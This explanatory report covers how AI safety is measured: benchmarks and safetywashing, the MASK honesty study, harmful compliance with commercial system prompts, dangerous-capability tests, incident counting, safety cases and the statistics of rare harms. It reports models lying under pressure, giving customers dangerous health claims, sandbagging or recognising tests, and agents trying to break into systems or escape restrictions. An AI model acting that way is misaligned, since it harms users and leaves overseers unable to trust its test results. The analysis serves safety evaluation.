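| Coping with misleading or altered text (ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++) | 81.5%, 65.5%, 45.8% |
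| Avoiding bias (Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ Ambiguous) | 33.2%, 28.5%, −37.3% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (GCG, human-written, TAP) | −28.4%, −31.4%, −42.8% |
| Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (chemical, cyber, biological) | −81.1%, −86.0%, −87.5% |

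"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to general capability. A developer could train a larger model, report a better score on one of these benchmarks and present the result as progress on safety, which the paper called safetywashing. It criticised Google DeepMind for reporting a version of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure when scores on that version had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators had intended that version as an ordinary question-answering test for comparison.

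Sometimes the problem is the score's formula. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, the first model gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.24, even though they are equally well calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a formula that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

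A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better informed. The correlation matters for deciding who deserves credit and where to spend more money, since a problem that shrinks as models grow may need less work from safety researchers. But the correlation doesn't prove that capability causes the better scores, because the companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety training.

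The 2024 study covered models that are now old, but later work supports its main warning. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which involved some of the same researchers, separated honesty from accuracy. The researchers put each model under pressure to state something false, then asked it about the same fact neutrally to find out what it believed. A model was inaccurate if its belief was wrong, and it lied if its statement under pressure contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

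Their honesty score also has a weakness. It is one minus the share of lies, and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. But they separately report how often each model answers honestly, and none of the leading models they show did so in more than 46% of cases.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful actions when they have the means, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general quality. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation can depend on the scoring rule, even within one benchmark. Models' F1 scores on R-Judge had a 76% correlation with their scores on a standard knowledge test, but their ability to recognise harmless records had only a 16% correlation with those scores.

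Wang and colleagues also give a reason to distrust correlations from a handful of models. They found a correlation of −64% between two safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models. They call their analysis exploratory, and they ran each model only once on each benchmark.

### Behaviour under commercial instructions

Most benchmarks test a model by itself, but businesses that build products on a model give it standing instructions, which their customers usually can't see. In the preprint *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested what happens when these instructions push sales. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping, in which the products with the highest profit margins were the most likely to hurt the customer. They ran each scenario with five sets of instructions, ranging from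 neutral to an extreme version that made revenue the only goal and told the model to leave out warnings that might put a buyer off.

One AI model played the customer and another graded the conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the user) to 10 (it fully complied with the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted a grade of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. The average grade was 1.08 with neutral instructions. Under the extreme instructions, six of the eight models each failed catastrophically in 17–41% of scenarios. Grok 4.1, for instance, told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

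None of the eight models clearly became more careful when more was at stake. In five of them, harmful compliance rose with the severity of the possible harm.

Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, so its perfect record deserves some suspicion. Petrova and Burden found that its grades agreed well with those of human raters and other models, and showed almost no bias towards itself. A larger limitation is that the conversations were simulated, with a customer designed to provoke failures. Few real businesses would write instructions as blunt as the extreme ones. Bad behaviour also occurred without commercial pressure. Under neutral instructions, Mistral Large offered to help a 19-year-old use a fake exchange programme to hide a trip to Syria from their parents.

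Still, the experiment shows that a model's good score without commercial instructions may be a poor guide to how it treats customers. Two of the eight models resisted the pressure almost completely, so better training can probably fix much of the problem. A developer could add scenarios with commercial instructions to its tests, though it might find that some paying customers prefer a model that obeys them.

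### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Benchmarks of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, while tests for dangerous capabilities measure what it could do if a user, or the model itself, tried to cause harm. Testers might ask it to break into a practice network or plan the steps for making a pathogen, often with safeguards switched off.

Developers use the results to decide which safeguards they need. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model's capability is "High", OpenAI will not deploy the model until the risk has been sufficiently reduced. If the capability is "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra models might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. It required its strictest security for work on them, and much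 of that work remained paused until the company could move it to better-protected systems.

A success on such a test shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since a determined attacker might succeed with better tools, more attempts or further training. A developer also has a reason not to try very hard for a high score, because one would bring delay and expense. The developer could limit the testers' time, give the model poor tools or choose tasks that differ from what attackers do. A test result therefore means little unless the developer also reports how much effort went into getting the best performance.

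These tests also don't measure whether the model would use its abilities. A weaker model might be less reliable and more prone to doing harm than a very capable one. Developers need to test both capability and behaviour, because capability limits how bad a failure could be and behaviour affects how often failures happen.

Models can often tell a test from real use, which weakens both kinds of measure. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to do this and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the tests, it will misbehave in 2% of them. If the next version recognises 90%, it will misbehave in 0.5%, a fourfold improvement in the score with no change in how the model behaves in real use.

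A model could also do worse on purpose in a test of dangerous capabilities, which would again make it look safer. Or it could look less safe than it is, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may play the villain in it. Testers can make a test harder to recognize by writing realistic prompts. MASK's prompts, for example, avoid placeholder names such as "John Doe". But testers can't be sure they have succeeded, and more tests of the same kind won't remove the error.

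### Incidents and near misses

Incidents are cases in which a model did harm, and near misses are cases in which it almost did. Both happen in real use, so they avoid many of the problems of artificial tests. They can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and says that improving on them led to safer behaviour in deployment. This is the company's own account, but most benchmarks lack this sort of link between scores and real behaviour.

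Incident counts are limited as a measure of safety because they depend on how hard people look. Suppose a developer's agents try to break into outside systems 200 times in a year and the company notices 10% of the attempts. It records 20 incidents. The next year the agents make only 100 attempts, but the company notices half of them and records 50. Its record looks much worse even though its agents have become safer. A manager who wants a good record can get one by monitoring less, defining "incident" narrowly or making staff afraid to report.

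Frequent, minor incidents may also have little to do with the worst danger. BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is the standard example. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about the risk of such a disaster. In January 2007 an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, similarly concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its five US refineries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

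Injury rates mostly count things like falls and cuts, which a company can reduce with handrails, gloves and reminders. Preventing an explosion depends on maintenance, working alarms and the design of the equipment. BP could therefore get better at the first while neglecting the second. Explosions are so rare that they barely affect the injury rate until one happens. (Companies often tie bonuses to such rates as well, which a later section discusses.)

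Near misses would have been a better measure, because they shared a cause with the explosion and there were enough of them to learn from. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years, and BP had not investigated them.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of the injury rate might be the number of offensive answers or user complaints. These are worth reducing for their own sake, but a fall in complaints is not evidence that the company can control its agents. To assess control, the developer should count the times an agent tried to get around a restriction, including attempts that a monitor stopped. Using this count to judge the risk of a catastrophe still assumes that a catastrophe would have the same causes as smaller failures, which is plausible for break-ins but less certain for a model that hides its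 intentions.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries have since adopted them, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their frameworks.

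A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and explains why the evidence supports each one. Suppose a developer claims that giving the public access to a model won't help an untrained person make a weapon that could kill 1,000 people. It might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, that its safeguards would block the request, and that monitors would catch anyone who got past them. Tests for dangerous capabilities support the first argument, attempts to bypass the safeguards support the second, and records of past misuse support the third. A critic can then challenge a particular step, perhaps by pointing out that a terrorist would have a year rather than the two days the testers had.

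This makes a safety case more informative than a list of scores, but it doesn't give a board a number to follow from quarter to quarter. It is also easy to write a bad safety case, because the writer usually works for the developer, knows which conclusion it wants, and may collect only favourable evidence. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document used only to approve a decision someone has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for how they affect people's reasoning and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Some AI researchers suggest a rival "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

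Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for AI come too late. Engineers in other industries begin a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. AI developers tend to write theirs around the decision to deploy, and to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its design, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the argument for its safety.

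The comparison is fair as a criticism of developers who leave safety to the end. They could, for example, leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data and record why. But engineers know far more about why an engine works than anyone knows about why a large model behaves as it does. Until that changes, a safety case for AI will have to rely more on testing than one for an engine, so the weaknesses of the tests will also weaken the case. The developer will also need to revise the case whenever it retrains the model, gives it new tools or sells it for a new use, because any of these could make the old evidence irrelevant.

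## Working out how much evidence a rare harm requires

A safety case often relies on tests in which nothing went wrong. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how many times the testers ran each test, and a rare harm can require a very large number of runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model causes some harm with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent, so one result doesn't change the odds of the next. A single test run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

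> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

> p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and p is the 95% upper limit on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting perfect records in keyhole surgery. In the published series it examined, no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel, but the upper limit on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

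If an AI model completes a thousand test runs without an incident, its incident rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 10 million uses a day, that could mean 30,000 incidents daily. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million, or about one incident a day, takes about 30 million clean runs. These would cost $3 million for short conversations at an assumed 10 cents each, or $600 million for long agent tasks at $20 each. One failure would raise the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the developer would need about 47 million runs to support the same claim.

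The true rate could be zero, so the upper limit isn't a best guess. Drug regulators tell companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. Harm can also look rarer than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a clean trial to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients. Similarly, an agent that plants a hidden flaw in a program would pass any test that ends when the program runs correctly.

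### Self-driving cars and aircraft software

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Their benchmark was American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
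|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark (if the cars never fail) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the benchmark | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that the cars were safe through test-driving alone before selling them.

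A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but a test that large would be hard to distinguish from a release. AI developers have the same problem. A model used 10 million times a day reaches 30 million uses in three days, so developers can gather the evidence quickly once the public is exposed to the risk.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied software that must almost never fail, such as flight controls with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what someone with no other knowledge of a program should conclude after it has run for T hours without failing. Their answer was that it will run for another t hours with probability:

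> T / (T + t)

When t equals T, this probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less as testing continues. At the 40th failure of one military-style command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. At the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they seldom cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

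*Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011) concludes that the original paper's basic message still held, although cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. Such tests shift the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. AI developers can also simulate millions of conversations, often with another model as the grader. If the grader can't recognise some kind of failure, it will miss it in every one of 30 million runs.

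### Why AI is harder

The calculations above assume that tests resemble real use. A developer can't sample the requests that users will make next month, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Thirty million clean runs would then put an upper limit on the rate of harm in the tests, but not in real use.

Developers also have to restart the count with each new model. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. Retraining can change far more than a repair does. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, the share of its responses that met the company's standard on a set of difficult mental-health conversations rose from 27% to 92%. The old version's record was therefore a poor guide to how the new one would behave, and although this update was an improvement, another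 could make things worse.

If failures are correlated, the number of runs overstates the amount of evidence. Suppose testers get their thousand clean runs by repeating 50 scenarios 20 times each. If the result depends almost entirely on the scenario, they have only about 50 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 6% rather than 0.3%. Correlation also matters after release, because every copy of a model has the same weights, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. An average of ten incidents a day could mean ten every day, or 3,650 on one day and none for the rest of the year.

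Even a perfectly known incident rate leaves out how bad the incidents are. Expected loss, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its cost, takes both into account. The following numbers are invented:

- Ordinary incidents happen once in 100,000 uses and cost $1,000 each. With 10 million uses a day, there are 36,500 a year, and the expected loss is $36.5 million.
- A catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year.

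The catastrophe accounts for over 96% of the total, so eliminating every ordinary incident would barely reduce it. Yet there is a 99% chance that a decade will pass without the catastrophe, and in that case the company would record only the $36.5 million a year from ordinary incidents. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the annual chance was below 1 in 1,000.

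If the annual chance were instead 1 in 100,000, the catastrophe would add only $10 million a year to the expected loss, and ordinary incidents would matter more. The company couldn't use a decade without a catastrophe to distinguish the two cases, since that would happen 99% of the time at the higher probability and 99.99% of the time at the lower one. The choice of what to work on therefore depends heavily on a probability that the company can't learn from its own records.

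### Counting rare conversations at OpenAI

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that, with over 800 million weekly users, these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures estimate how many users may be in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed.

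To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad responses, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for the signs in real traffic. OpenAI said its first results might change materially as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot when the conversations being counted are this rare. It didn't publish a sample size or an error rate for the estimates.

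Identifying users who show signs of suicidal planning is probably harder than getting a large enough sample, since 100,000 users would include about 150 of them. If a detector catches 90% of the 150 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users, it flags 135 people correctly and about 100 wrongly. If it wrongly flags 0.2% instead, the total number flagged rises from about 235 to about 335, an increase of over 40%, even though the users are the same. OpenAI described this as a trade-off between precision and recall, and said that catching a useful share of dangerous conversations means accepting some false alarms.

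The problem gets worse as the harm gets rarer. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) analyses a newborn screening test that had given about 13,000 correct negative results before its first positive. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the test wrongly flags one healthy baby in 13,000, a baby who tests positive has only a 4.9% chance of having the disorder. A developer whose monitor raises its first alarm about a very rare kind of misbehaviour would have similar reason to doubt the alarm.

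OpenAI also tested the model on conversations selected because it was likely to handle them badly, and cautioned that the error rates on these don't represent ordinary use. It estimated that the update had cut poor responses in real conversations about mental health and self-harm by 65%, but didn't say how common they had been, so nobody outside the company can work out how many remain. The standard for a poor response is also uncertain, because the clinicians who graded the answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

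### Ways to need fewer trials

Safety engineers rarely rely on failure-free runs alone. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, part of a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would cut the required distance to about a million miles. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal. But those million miles would have to be crash-free, and Google's cars had already had 11 crashes, most of them minor, in about 1.3 million miles.

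Counting crashes works because people know roughly how many crashes there are for each death. Nobody knows that ratio for a harm that has never occurred. Suppose monitors stop 1,000 attempts by agents to escape their restrictions in a year, and none leads to a disaster. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of such attempts could still end in disaster, which is three disasters a year. A year without a disaster gives the same limit even if nobody counts the attempts. Counting them still helps people find causes to fix, but it can't show that a disaster is unlikely unless people have some other reason to think that attempts seldom escalate.

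Stress tests can reduce the number of runs needed far more. Suppose a model can cause a certain harm only in situations that make up one in 100,000 uses, and the testers know how to create them. If 3,000 runs in those situations produce no harm, the rate of harm in them is at most 1 in 1,000, and the overall rate is at most 1 in 100 million. Ordinary testing would need 300 million runs to show this. But the advantage disappears if the testers have missed some of the dangerous situations. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers can often overload a physical structure and infer that it will survive normal use, while software usually has no comparable scale of stress. For a harm that has never occurred, stress tests are most convincing when experts know what an attacker would have to ask for, as with some weapons, and less convincing when the trigger could be something nobody has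 imagined.

Developers can also test components separately. Imagine that an attacker must get past a model's refusals, a monitor and a check on the user's identity. About 300 clean runs on each would show that each fails at most 1% of the time, and multiplying the three limits gives one in a million. That takes 900 runs instead of 3 million. (*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than 95%, so the true figure could be better still.)

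The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, the real failure rate is at least a thousand times the calculated one. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A monitor built from the same model it monitors may well share its weaknesses. Still, this approach works better than the others for a harm that has never occurred, because developers can measure how often each barrier fails without waiting for a catastrophe, although they have to know all the routes by which one could happen.

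Finally, people can combine test results with what they already know. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) considered a new dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk of a reaction. But the old dye caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. They supposed that doctors expected about the same risk from the new dye and were 95% sure that it was below 0.75%. Combining this belief with the results from the 167 patients lowered the limit to 0.11%.

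A participant in another mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticised Kalra and Paddock for leaving out this kind of knowledge, since nobody would build a self-driving car without many precautions. The participant conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence in a car after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. In an extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who can test a program for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds that it will run for a million, essentially has to believe it before testing.

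Prior knowledge is weakest for a harm that has never occurred, because there is no equivalent of the old dye. A developer could point to its past releases, but if it starts with no other information, five releases without a catastrophe imply only a 6 in 7 chance that the next will also avoid one. Even that assumes the next model is like the previous five, which may have been harmless only because they weren't capable enough to do serious damage. Clean test results won't settle a disagreement either. If one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion per use and another at one in 100 billion, both are almost certain that a thousand runs will be clean, so a clean result gives them little reason to change their minds.

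Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems so that they don't need such reliable software. Under British guidance on nuclear plants, for example, designers couldn't assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could similarly keep an agent on a network with no route to the outside, and test the network's barriers as well as the agent.

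## Combining safety and profit in one decision rule

Even a developer that knew the exact chance of a disaster would have to decide how much profit to give up to reduce it. Suppose a company has finished training a model and has three options. The numbers are invented, and profit is in millions of dollars.

| Option | Profit | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 2% |
| Add safeguards first | 80 | 0.5% |
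| Wait for better safety research | 30 | 0.1% |

No option beats another on both safety and profit, so managers can't choose between them by following an instruction to "maximise profit and safety". They need a decision rule, which is a stated method for choosing between options that do better on different objectives.

### Jensen's case for a single objective

Jensen (2001) argued in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension at once, so anyone who wants to act purposefully needs a single-valued objective. For a company, he thought this should be its total long-run market value, including its debt and other financial claims as well as its shares.

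Jensen was arguing against stakeholder theory, the view that managers should take account of everyone with an interest in the company, such as employees, customers and local communities. He complained that its supporters refuse to specify how managers should trade these interests off, which leaves managers unaccountable. In the example, one manager could release now and cite the benefit to customers, and another could wait and cite the danger to the public. If neither has to state what safety is worth, nobody can show that either chose badly. In a reprint of the paper, Jensen (2010) added that this helps explain why many managers like the theory.

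Jensen made the same criticism of the balanced scorecard, a management tool that Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992. It tracks financial results alongside measures of customers, internal processes and learning. Jensen objected that a scorecard can list two dozen measures without specifying the trade-offs between them, so it never produces an overall score. An AI developer's scorecard might show that revenue rose 40%, harmful answers fell by a third, and break-ins by its AI agents rose from two to five. A board couldn't tell from these figures whether the year had gone well overall.

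Jensen wanted each organisation or division to have one true score, with other measures helping managers understand how to raise it. At lower levels of the company, that score generally wouldn't be market value, so a safety team could have its own under his approach. He is right that a scorecard without weights can't settle a decision. But a board can still use one to notice a problem that a single total would hide, such as a rise in break-ins during a very profitable year.

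He claimed that society does best when every firm maximises its market value, provided that there are no externalities or monopolies and that all goods have prices. Frontier AI doesn't meet these strong conditions. Few companies can train the most capable models, nobody sells reductions in the chance of a catastrophe, and outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

The externality alone can reverse the decision. Suppose a disaster would cost society 10,000, but the developer can lose at most 1,000, its entire worth. The developer's expected loss is then a tenth of society's.

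| Option | Profit minus the company's expected loss | Profit minus society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 80 | −100 |
| Add safeguards first | 75 | 30 |
| Wait | 29 | 20 |

A developer that maximised its own value would release now, even though this is the worst option for society. However, Jensen said that a firm can't maximise its value if it ignores its stakeholders, a position he called "enlightened value maximisation". This would deal with harms that also hurt the company, such as an unreliable product that drives customers away, but not with a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

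### The replies to Jensen

In *Corporate Governance* (2000), a working paper that *Econometrica* published the following year, the French economist Jean Tirole defined corporate governance as the design of institutions that make managers take the welfare of all stakeholders into account. Yet he defended shareholder value in some circumstances, for three reasons. Investors are more willing to fund a company they control, because they can better protect their money. A single group in control can also make decisions without deadlock. Finally, managers have a clearer mission and sharper incentives when they serve shareholders alone, partly because their success at serving everyone else is hard to measure. Accountants have only rough proxies, such as the number of layoffs, for a company's contribution to the welfare of its workers or customers. There is also no equivalent of a share price, because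 workers and customers don't trade their relationships with the company in a liquid market.

Without such a measure, managers can justify almost anything. In one of Tirole's examples, a manager hires his brother-in-law as a supplier and says the brother-in-law's production process is good for the environment. A developer could similarly describe buying more computing power as an investment in safety research.

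Tirole added that a good measure of stakeholders' welfare would remove the objection to shareholder value, because contracts could then make the company pay for any harm it caused. This works for moderate harms that people can trace to the company, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt it, even if everyone agreed on the cost.

Tirole's other suggestions were to rule out the actions most likely to hurt people who don't control the company, and to make those people less exposed to its decisions. Lenders' contracts do both, since they forbid certain actions, set a fixed payment, and often let the lender get out early. A person who might die in an AI-assisted pandemic has no such contract and no way out, so only restrictions on what the developer may do can help. Tirole noted that laws and regulations have to take over where private contracts don't work, as with pollution, and this argument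 applies to AI better than to most industries.

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) challenged Jensen's objective on the grounds that shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution might want a company they partly own to do the same.

The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave their owners to spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since a shareholder can give away a dividend as easily as the company can give away its profit. But they reject it when a company can't separate the harm from the profit. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings may do more good by having Walmart stop selling the magazines than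 by spending their dividends on gun control. The argument is at least as strong for AI, because no shareholder could use a dividend to undo a catastrophe or recall a model whose weights are public.

In their model, a company chooses between a clean option and a dirty one that is more profitable but does some damage to outsiders. A shareholder who puts a weight of λ (between 0 and 1) on that damage votes for the clean option if:

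> clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage

If the clean option makes $100 and the dirty one makes $150 but does $60 of damage, the shareholder votes for the clean option only if λ is above 5/6. In the release example, adding safeguards reduces profit by 20. If a disaster would cost 2,000, the safeguards reduce expected damage by 30, so a shareholder would vote for them if λ is above 2/3.

Hart and Zingales think companies should hold such votes, partly because takeovers push companies to put profit first. A bidder who cares only about money could offer $120 for the clean company above and make it dirty, which would raise its value to $150. Each small shareholder expects their own decision not to affect whether the bid succeeds, so even those who would have voted against the change sell their shares. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", but say American courts and takeover defences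 have made it less of a danger than it was.

Shareholder voting would solve only part of the problem for AI. Shareholders who care about outsiders could make a developer safer, but most people exposed to a disaster own no shares in the company. The voters would also need to know how much damage to expect, and voting can't provide that estimate.

Other economists have tried to keep Jensen's single objective while changing what goes into it. In *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015) found that competing firms spend too little on preventing certain risks to the people who depend on them. They proposed creating property rights for employees and consumers and telling managers to maximise the total value of these rights and the shares. This gives managers one number to maximise, so it avoids Jensen's objection about leaving them without a score. But they found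 that this rule produces the best outcome only when there is a single firm. There are several frontier AI developers, and many of the people at risk are neither their employees nor their customers.

In *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism*, Mayer (2020) defended stakeholder governance against two scholars who had argued that it either amounts to pursuing long-run shareholder value or gives directors unmanageable trade-offs. Mayer replied that shareholder governance is full of trade-offs too, and that judging them is a basic part of a board's job. Mayer is right, since even a board that cares only about market value has to weigh a likely profit this year against a speculative one in ten years.

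Mayer also thinks a company's purpose and values are a better standard for holding its managers to account than long-run shareholder value. This is less convincing for AI developers, whose stated purposes tend to be vague. For instance, "Benefits all of humanity" is compatible with all three options in the example. Jensen's demand for explicit trade-offs is therefore still sound despite his critics' objections, but AI's externalities make market value the wrong objective.

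### Five ways to choose

The most direct way to make the trade-off explicit is a weighted sum. The developer estimates L, the cost of a disaster in the same units as profit, and picks the option with the highest value of:

> profit − (chance of disaster × L)

Moving from release now to safeguards costs 20 and cuts the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if 0.015 × L is more than 20, or L is above 1,333. Moving from safeguards to waiting costs another 50 and cuts the chance by only 0.4 points, so it is worthwhile only if L is above 12,500. The developer should therefore release now if L is below 1,333, add safeguards if it is between 1,333 and 12,500, and wait if it is higher.

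This method uses all the information in the table, and a small change in risk or profit never counts for more than it should. But it allows any risk if the profit is high enough. If releasing now were worth 10,000 instead of 100, a developer with an L of 100,000 would accept the 2% chance of disaster, even though other people would suffer most of the harm.

Alternatively, the developer can set a safety limit and maximise profit within it. A limit of a 1% chance of disaster rules out releasing now, and adding safeguards is the more profitable of the two remaining options. Nobody has to put a price on a disaster, and an outsider can check the decision if they trust the estimate of the risk.

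But a limit makes small differences near it matter too much. A release with a 1.01% chance of disaster is forbidden however useful it is, while one with a 0.99% chance is allowed even if another $1 million would halve the risk. Limits on single releases also don't control the total risk. Ten releases that each have a 0.9% chance of disaster have an 8.6% chance of causing at least one, if the risks are independent.

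A developer could instead give safety strict priority, choosing the safest option and considering profit only to break a tie. In this example it would wait, whatever L was. If it could also reduce the risk to zero by cancelling the model, it would cancel. Hardly any company could survive by following this rule literally, since there is nearly always some way to give up a lot of profit for a tiny gain in safety.

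Strict priority is a counterexample to Jensen because it shows that purposeful behaviour requires a consistent ranking of the options, but not necessarily a single-valued objective. It gives a definite answer to every choice, yet the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no single number can represent such a ranking when both quantities vary continuously. Each level of risk would need its own separate range of scores for the different levels of profit, and there are too many levels of risk to fit all those ranges on one line.

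Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, argued in the 1950s that people usually can't find the best option and don't try to. Instead, they set a target for each goal and accept the first option that meets them all. He called this satisficing. If the developer wants a profit of at least 70 and a risk of at most 1%, it will add safeguards. If it wants a profit of only 25, adding safeguards and waiting both meet its targets, so it will choose whichever it considers first.

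Satisficing saves effort when options are hard to find or compare, but it is weak when no option meets every target. Suppose a developer wants a profit of 90 and a risk below 1%, and can't get both. In Simon's account, people lower targets they can't meet, but the rule doesn't specify which one to lower. Investors can see the profit number, so a developer under pressure will probably relax the safety target.

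In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described how companies often avoid choosing between goals. A company is a coalition of people with different goals, and it limits conflict by attending to those goals in turn. It might satisfy the sales department one month and the production department the next, without working out whether it could satisfy both. An AI developer does something similar if it hurries to launch a model, has an embarrassing incident and then spends a few months on safety.

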